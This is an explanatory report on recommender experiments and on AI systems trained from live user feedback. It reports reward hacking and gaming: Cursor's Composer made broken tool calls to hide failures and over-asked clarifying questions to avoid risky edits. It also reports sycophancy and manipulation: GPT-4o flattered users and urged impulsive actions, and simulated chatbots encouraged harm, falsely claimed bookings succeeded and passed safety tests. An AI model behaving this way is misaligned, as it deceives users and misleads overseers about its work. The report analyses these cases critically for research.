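Streams, clicks and viewing hours record what people do with a feed, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether it has changed their opinions. Kalra's survey of TipTop users found no detectable difference in political attitudes after personalisation stopped, and much larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram found none either. But on X, people who began using the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions, and people who gave it up did not move back.

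### X's algorithm, switched on and off

In 2023, X offered its users two feeds. The "For you" tab ranked posts with an algorithm and added some from accounts the user did not follow, while the "Following" tab showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared the two feeds without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid everyone to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Between July and September, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after this period.

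At the start, 24 per cent of them used the chronological feed and 76 per cent the algorithmic one, which was the default. The study therefore contains two experiments. Among 1,206 chronological users, about half switched the algorithm on. Among 3,759 algorithmic users, about half switched it off. These are the raw averages at the end:

| Opinion | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
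|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Gauthier and colleagues also combined the survey questions into indices. They measured these in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers spread around the average. Switching the algorithm on had these effects, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

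- Policy priorities became more conservative by 0.11 SD (0.02 to 0.20).
- Belief that the Trump investigations were unacceptable rose by 0.08 SD (0.01 to 0.16).
- Attitudes to the war in Ukraine moved towards the Kremlin's position by 0.12 SD (0.03 to 0.21).
- An index of all these questions moved in the conservative direction by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21).

A shift of 0.12 SD would take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

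The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other. The combined estimate was −0.004 SD, and the reported p-value implies an interval of roughly ±0.04. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

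Switching the algorithm off changed none of the political measures. Fully reversing the effect of switching it on would have lowered the combined index by about 0.12 SD. Instead, the estimate was a rise of 0.017 SD, and its p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal is very unlikely. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the team had expected some effect on attitudes, but not one that was so one-sided.

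The evidence for the first half of the asymmetry is weaker than for the second because it comes from a group a third of the size. Gauthier and colleagues chose the sample size to fit their budget, without formally calculating how many people they needed. With 1,206 people, an effect much below 0.08 SD would not have reached statistical significance, so the published figures could be too high. But the team registered the experiment in advance, and the combined index guards against selecting only the questions whose answers happened to shift. The shift seems to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample is too small to test these differences reliably.

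### The accounts people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts under each setting, to see what the algorithm promoted. A language model then sorted the posts by type and political leaning. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common, and posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common.

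The proposed explanation for the asymmetry runs through the list of accounts that each person follows:

1. The algorithm shows someone posts from a conservative activist they do not follow.
2. They like what they see and follow the account.
3. They switch to the chronological feed, which shows posts from every account they follow, including the activist's.

Switching the algorithm off removes the ranking but keeps the accounts that the ranking led people to choose. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, those who had switched the algorithm on followed conservative activists more, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32). They were no more likely than before to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Those who had switched it off followed the same kinds of account as those who had kept it on.

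Gauthier and colleagues then looked at what people's chronological feeds contained, including the feeds that algorithmic users would have seen if they had switched tabs. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds had 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts (2.6 to 15.5), an increase of about 60 per cent. There was no such gap before the experiment.

This supports each step, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and later off. The claim that the algorithm had already changed its long-term users' views is an inference, because the researchers did not observe those people when they started using it. The table above is consistent with the claim, since seven weeks on the algorithm brought new users' answers close to those of people who had used it all along. But people had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed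 were slightly older, better educated and more likely to be white, and they used X more often. Weighting the two groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might still lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the algorithm.

The researchers measured people's follows and views only at the end, so it is also uncertain whether following an activist changed someone's view of Ukraine or a changed view led them to follow the activist.

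### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments with outside academics around the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that moved consenting users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

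Other teams in the project changed the contents of the feed and also found no detectable effect on attitudes:

- Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users.
- Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, studied the sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. Removing these sources cut people's exposure to them by about 70 per cent.
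- *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covers an experiment that removed political adverts for the six weeks before the election.

Some of these changes were small. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calculates that removing the untrustworthy sources cut about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

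The published dispute is about the control group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed around the election to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. For part of the study period, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a temporarily altered algorithm, and they did not report the changes. Bagchi and colleagues found in a separate dataset of Facebook links that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent from 3 November.

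Guess and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the share of such content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent for the whole experiment and had not affected the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. The measures covered only the last 51 or so of the experiment's 91 days, so on these figures they explain less than half of the gap. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

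The dispute weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. In an analysis of the Meta experiments' statistics, Cunningham (2023) notes that people answered the attitude questions, on average, about a month and a half into the experiment. That falls in the second week of November, so most of what they had seen by then predated the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. However, the exact dates of most of the 63 changes are not public, and Cunningham adds that Facebook had already sharply reduced partisan content before the experiment.

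The project's independence is also disputed. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration. Wagner called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Slanted videos and re-ranked posts

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and used recommendations collected from YouTube. Participants watched or skipped a first video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. Some people got three suggestions that shared the political slant of the video they had just watched, while others got an even split. Another experiment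 tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

Across four experiments with 8,883 people, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their attitudes. The starting video had some effect on people with moderate views. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say that their design cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on small, susceptible groups. The recommender followed a fixed rule and did not learn from its viewers.

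Feeds can change affective polarisation, at least when researchers rank posts for that purpose. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension and a language model to re-rank people's X feeds as they scrolled. They moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down, which changed how people felt about the other side. Democrats and Republicans responded in similar ways, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

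*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a related effect on Twitter (now X). After reading each post, people said how they felt about their own political group and the opposing one. Posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left them warmer towards their own group and colder towards the other than posts from the chronological timeline did. The study measured immediate reactions, and the paper notes that it is unclear whether they last.

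### What could reconcile the results?

The X and Meta findings conflict less than they seem to. Both experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, and their attitudes did not change. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation. The findings would conflict only if switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had never had it did not affect their opinions about current events, which the Meta experiments did not test. Earlier exposure to the algorithm is therefore the simplest explanation for Meta's null results, but it is hard to test because few people on a large platform have never used its algorithm.

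The platforms also differ in how much political content people see. About half of the posts that participants saw on X were political, compared with 14 per cent on Facebook and 5 per cent on Instagram in Cunningham's figures for the Meta experiments' control groups. The methods behind these figures differ, but the gap is large. An algorithm has more opportunity to affect political opinions when it reorders a more political feed. Timing also matters. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment after Elon Musk had bought X, and they say that X's effects depend on the owner's preferences. The Meta experiments took place during a fiercely contested election, when many people had probably made up their minds.

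Duration explains why half an hour of YouTube-style videos might have less effect than seven weeks on X. It does not explain the difference between the X and Meta results, because people on Facebook and Instagram had spent a similar time on their new feeds when they answered the attitude questions.

Differences in statistical power do not explain the different results on X and Meta either. The Meta experiments on feed ranking had intervals of about ±0.03 SD for affective polarisation, and similar ones for most other attitudes, so they would have detected an effect of 0.12 SD on those measures. But even experiments of that size could miss a slow build-up. Cunningham notes that affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. At a steady pace, that is roughly 0.003 SD in a month and a half, a tenth of what the experiments could detect, so they might have found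 nothing even if social media had caused the entire rise.

Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, because each changed part of each participant's feed for a few weeks and left their friends' feeds alone. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation was rising for two decades before social media existed, it rose most among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with the same platforms show no similar rise.

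Randomised experiments also miss effects that spread between people. Someone whose Facebook feed is chronological still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and both the treatment and control groups will read them. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are therefore better suited to studying effects on individuals than effects on a whole society, such as polarisation.

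### Opinions and reward

These experiments all compare feeds, or versions of a feed that researchers edited. None compares a learner whose reward rises when opinions shift with a learner whose reward does not. The X experiment is good evidence that a deployed feed changed some users' opinions, but not that this change increased the algorithm's reward or that the algorithm promoted conservative posts for that reason.

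Engagement rose by 0.14 SD (0.03 to 0.25) when people switched on X's algorithm. But the posts it picked had on average nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so people may simply have found them more engaging. The algorithm could have favoured conservative posts without changing anyone's mind, either because those posts already drew more replies or because someone at the company had set its weights to favour them.

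A change of opinion need not raise engagement. A reader who likes 5 posts in every 100 and comes to distrust Zelensky may still like 5 in every 100, only different ones. Engagement can also change while opinions stay the same, as it did when Facebook users no longer had the algorithmic feed and spent less time on the site. X's algorithm would receive more reward from a shift in opinion only if the people who shifted then clicked, replied or returned more than they otherwise would have. Following more activists might have that effect, since it gives people more posts to react to, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test this.

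## What happened when coding assistants and chatbots learned from live users?

Training a coding assistant or chatbot on users' reactions can change what it writes as well as what it shows, whereas X's algorithm chooses among posts that people have already written. Most companies that build language models train them on fixed datasets or the judgements of paid raters, and release a new version every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains on its users' reactions and releases new versions several times a day.

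### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it is confident enough, it shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, says the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and gives a simplified version of its reward:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
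- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive when the chance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

Cursor trains with the REINFORCE update, using this reward. The update is only correct for data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

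Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 on the same work, and programmers would again accept about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. On these figures, the model mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

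Jain's formula draws the state of the code from a fixed distribution, the same assumption that a basic bandit makes about its visitors. In practice, accepted suggestions become part of the code that Tab reads next. Programmers might also start accepting suggestions out of habit and checking them less carefully, which would raise the acceptance rate even if the suggestions didn't improve. The training rule doesn't reward Tab for creating that habit, but the reported figures don't rule out that the habit formed.

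How feedback is measured also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's loop. The imitation counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it would be recorded as rejecting it, so the rule favours suggestions that are quick to read. GitHub trains its own edit suggestions partly by having a large language model grade them against written criteria, rather than using live reactions.

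### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, explain that coding models usually train in simulated environments, and that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Training on live use avoids having to simulate the person. Each cycle has five steps:

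1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version.
2. A data pipeline turns those responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of coding tests and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The tests in step 4 can catch a version that has become worse at coding, but they would probably miss a change in how it deals with people unless someone had written a test for that.

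In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or any margin of error. Users may have sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups because the work was better, or because more of them gave up on their tasks.

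### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer improved its reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The pipeline used to discard any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

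A policy-gradient update could produce the broken calls without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. A failed attempt earns a negative reward, which makes attempts on similar tasks less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, everything else becomes more likely, including broken calls. The pipeline had discarded the examples with broken calls, so no update made those calls less likely.

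Discarding the failures also inflates the recorded success rate. Suppose Composer succeeds on 90 per cent of 80 easy tasks and 25 per cent of 20 hard ones, for 77 successes in 100. If it sends broken calls on all the hard tasks, it succeeds on only 72, but its recorded success rate rises to 90 per cent because the 20 failures are discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

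In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of success then earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question is the better choice. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but this reward did not penalize asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

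Tab also receives a reward of 0 when it suggests nothing, but this does the programmer little harm because they can keep typing. Composer's users had asked for something and were still waiting for it.

Neither trick was user tampering, because the users wanted working code throughout. Composer gained because the pipeline did not accurately record what users experienced.

### Do real users make hacking harder?

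Jackson and colleagues say that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training because the model can exploit any step between a user's response and the reward. But they also argue that it is harder to get away with, because real people trying to get something done will object, while a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model.

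That condition failed in both cases. Programmers presumably disliked the broken calls, but the pipeline discarded the records in which their reactions would have counted. Cursor credits its own monitoring for catching the problem with the questions. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the broken calls, and a company can report only the hacks it has caught.

Their argument is stronger for code than for most other uses of language models. Users can see when code doesn't run, and Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents work alone for longer, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but to be based on finished work. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would then get a larger share of its training data from people the model had already influenced.

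People who ask a chatbot for reassurance have no comparable way to test the answer, and a wrong reply may please them most.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Few chatbots learn as often as Composer. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes two obstacles to learning from deployment. The servers that train the model usually can't access the environments where people use it, and those environments return text, such as error messages, instead of numerical rewards. The paper proposes extracting lessons from the text and training on them. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines what shoppers do with the instructions they give the agent in conversation.

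ChatGPT has learned from its users through periodic updates. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in roughly the model's first year. For each update, engineers tested many changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The update of 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll back the update three days later.

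When training the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several it already used. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving one signal more weight can change which reply scores highest, as with the weights in X's ranking formula. Here, a flattering reply could outscore an honest one even if users' tastes stayed the same. OpenAI does not blame the thumbs data alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

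User feedback also influenced the decision to launch. Users in A/B tests liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the version because users had responded well. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports from four employees that users of this version were also more likely to come back daily. The A/B test was therefore an outer loop that could favour a version because it brought people back, even if the thumbs data rewarded only single replies.

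The withdrawal did not remove the problem entirely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to its March version, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, also counted among the sycophantic ones. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report whose unnamed sources say that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on comparisons in which users picked the better of two responses, and that ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on a public site where people vote between two models' answers.

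In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but flattery may also increase long-term satisfaction. In a study that Platformer describes, people whose behaviour a chatbot had endorsed rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again.

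OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, and that it does not aim to hold their attention. People can also return out of habit. In December 2025, according to the report that Low reproduces, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had adjusted training so that these signals would not become too powerful.

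It is harder to establish whether GPT-4o changed its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of them would have become ill anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

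Some users became attached to GPT-4o and campaigned against its retirement in 2026. OpenAI told users that its later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth (Fortune, 2026). GPT-4o may have led these users to prefer warmth, or people who already preferred it may have been more likely to keep using the model and give feedback.

### Hearts from Meta AI's users

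OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of user feedback can't be isolated from its account. Meta ran a cleaner test on its chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also received rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each version received at least a million user prompts.

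| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about 0.1 per cent of replies, so the 28 per cent gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 95 per cent interval for the moderate version runs from about 1 to 19 per cent. It is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent when one person can send many.

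The frequent goodbyes are a reward hack. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. If the extra goodbyes had earned hearts at the same doubled rate, they would explain only about 2 points of the 28 per cent gain. Most of the rest probably came from the model's more cheerful tone, since reply length hardly changed.

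The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may care most about a cheerful tone. Han and colleagues propose using the reward model to block releases that would lower the number of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that using the reward model alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

The test shows that training on hearts changed the model and that people responded, but nobody measured whether the users changed. Like OpenAI's models, this one was trained in batches, and each version took one to two days of computing.

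### Targeting susceptible users in simulation

An average rating can hide how a model treats different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to test whether a model would learn to treat susceptible people differently. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to the simulated users, other language models gave each conversation a positive or negative rating, and training on those ratings produced the model for the next round. There were four settings:

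- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
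- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user, however extreme their views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. The model still learned to encourage harm when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, and it gave the others appropriate advice.

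Such a small share is enough because the model can tell users apart. Suppose that 98 users in 100 reward only honest advice and 2 reward only encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 positive ratings, one that always encourages gets 2, and one that gives each user the response they reward gets 100. The model used background text about each user to do this, such as a description that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still emerged when the text did not say that they were gullible.

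Several safeguards failed or only partly worked:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into training had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. They improved the model's scores on public tests, which made it look safer than it was.
- A second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, and the model steered people away from booking instead.
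- Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model, probably because the test questions lacked the clues that set off the harmful replies.

Filtering worked poorly partly because the borderline conversations that passed the filter were enough for the model to learn the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

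Most of these behaviours did not require the model to change users. In the therapy setting, it identified users who already rewarded encouragement, and in the booking setting, it exploited what users could not see. The advice setting comes closer to user tampering, because the model changed what people decided to do, which raised their later ratings. But in the simulation, the harmful choice turned out well for the user, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

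The experiments show that a simple training loop can find and exploit a small group of users if they give the kind of feedback the simulation assumes. The same harmful behaviours emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, because repeated deployment would be costly and could raise ethical problems. They tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce much more harm than horizons of one or two steps. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a chatbot would behave if it were rewarded for whether people come back next month.

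## Do deployed learners seek to change users, or do so as a side effect?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that ordinary social media feeds already change people in order to earn more reward. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers an algorithm that tries to maximise clicks. The obvious method is to find items that the user likes. Russell says the better method is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". His argument has three steps:

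1. A feed gets more clicks from someone whose clicks it can predict.
2. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
3. The algorithm learns to change its environment, which here is the user's mind, in whatever way raises its reward.

Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the results. Computing's *Social media* reports that he repeated the claim in his BBC Reith Lectures, where he said these algorithms had done more than any dictator in history to change what people take in.

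Making a user more predictable helps a feed only if it also brings more clicks, since someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Suppose a reader clicks on 40 in 100 news stories and the feed cannot predict which ones. The reader then becomes a partisan who clicks on 80 in 100 stories from one side and none from the other. A balanced mix would still get 40 clicks in 100, but the feed can now show only one side and get 80. So an incentive of the kind Russell describes can exist. In his third step, Russell also claims that real feeds have learned to act on it.

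### Simpler explanations

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, opened an online discussion of Russell's passage. zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain in clicks should be tiny beside random noise and beside the gain from showing people what they already like.

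Noise is a smaller obstacle for a platform than this suggests. If an item raises people's later click rate from 40 to 40.1 per cent, an experiment needs about 3.8 million later showings in each of two randomised groups to detect the difference four times in five. One person's records could never be enough to detect it, but a large platform collects that much data quickly. A recommender in training does not run such clean comparisons, though. Luo and colleagues, who studied sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform, also describe an "inaction zone" in which weak evidence leaves the policy unchanged because updates are costly or need a strong enough signal.

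In the same discussion, the commenter reallyeli offers a simpler explanation of radical feeds. People click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising feed shows it to them, and seeing it makes them more extreme. On this account, the feed can radicalise users without giving up any clicks. zdgroff adds that changing someone probably takes prolonged exposure, and that the clicks a feed collects during that time should outweigh any later gain from having changed them. A third commenter, nora, defends Russell, arguing that if preferences are malleable and algorithms are strong enough to detect this, training puts real pressure on them to exploit it.

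SamClarke, also in the discussion, thinks it doesn't matter whether a model radicalises people "intentionally". If changing users is a good way to score well, training can produce a model that does this even if the model has no goals. reallyeli is willing to drop the word "intentionally", but still asks why training selected this model rather than another, and whether the change in users is part of the reason.

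Some deployed learners are myopic, which is another reason to doubt Russell's third step. X's ranking formula and Kuaishou's OneRec score each item by the user's response to that item, so their training does not directly reward changing the user. But Kuaishou's retention learner does count later visits, and Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can favour long-term gains even when the learners inside it are myopic. Another commenter, Flodorner, notes that Facebook has tested deep reinforcement learning on its notifications, which suggests some planning ahead, though it is unclear whether a myopic bandit would have done as well. Russell's description fits some deployed systems much better than others.

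The measured effects on users are also modest. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, call the evidence for all three effects mixed, partly because researchers define them differently. The NESS (2026), a blog, summarises research in which people on average stay within mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of their own behaviour, but with a lot of variation. The experiment on X did find a shift in opinions, but of only about 0.12 standard deviations. These results are evidence against the consequences Russell lists, but weaker evidence against his third step, since a learner could pursue a small gain.

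Some critics would say that people, not algorithms, choose what a feed maximises, and Russell largely agrees. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he sees the effect on users as a by-product of design that researchers did not intend, and says that revenue makes an algorithm harder to change once the effect is known. Google's advertising group changed its objective after measuring how poor ads affected people's willingness to click, so operators can act on such evidence if they collect it. But operators' responsibility for the reward does not settle how a learner pursues it.

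### An experiment that would separate the two

zdgroff proposed an experiment in which one group of people uses a recommender and another does not. Both groups then move to the same environment, and researchers check whether the first group has become more predictable. reallyeli objected that this would show an effect on users without showing why the algorithm produced it. A better test would offer the algorithm two items, one likely to get a click now and the other less likely to get one but more polarising. Kasirzadeh and Evans later built essentially this choice into their simulation of political news.

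Kasirzadeh and Evans formally define tampering as exploited if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected later preferences. Suppose a feed trained to maximize long-term clicks can show a calm article, which gets 10 clicks per 100 showings, or an angry one that makes readers more partisan and easier to please. If the angry article gets 12 clicks per 100, the feed would show it even if readers never changed, so the change in readers is a side effect. If it gets only 8, the feed would show the calm article if readers never changed, so a feed that shows the angry one has learned to do so because readers change.

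reallyeli guessed that training would produce the same model in both worlds, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. The answer depends on how often the most clicked item is also the one that changes people most.

No platform can stop real people from being affected by what they see, but it could approximate the test in several ways:

- **Long holdouts.** The platform keeps a random group of users on a fixed feed for months while everyone else uses the learning one. It then clears the stored histories and gives both groups the same feed. If users of the learning feed now click more, the learner gains from the way it changed them. This would not show that the gain shaped its choices.
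- **Training with and without future credit.** Two copies of a learner serve separate random groups, and only the discount factor differs, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. If the copy that plans ahead accepts fewer clicks now in order to show polarising items, that is good evidence for Russell's claim. However, it might also plan ahead for harmless reasons, for example because a satisfying video brings people back tomorrow.
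- **Re-randomising users during training.** Twenty learners train side by side, without sharing data, and each user moves to a randomly chosen learner every day. A learner meets a user it has influenced on only one later day in twenty, so it collects about a twentieth of the resulting clicks. The comparison is with twenty learners that keep their own users. This also removes credit for bringing satisfied people back, so it has the same ambiguity as changing the discount factor.

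A platform could also build a simulator from its own logs, switch off the effect of recommendations on preferences, and retrain the learner. This test matches the definition exactly, but its result would be only as reliable as the simulator. Carroll and colleagues' learned model of users gave a harmful recommender more than twice its true score. Using several of these designs together would help because their weaknesses differ.

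Outsiders can't run these tests on a real platform. Researchers can use a browser extension to change what people see, or pay people to switch feeds, but neither changes the reward on which the platform trains its model. Published code doesn't include users to test on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* relied partly on leaked Facebook files and what it calls minimal public documentation to explain how these systems work. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and Pedreschi, 2021) proposed a collaborative method for studying how recommenders affect users.

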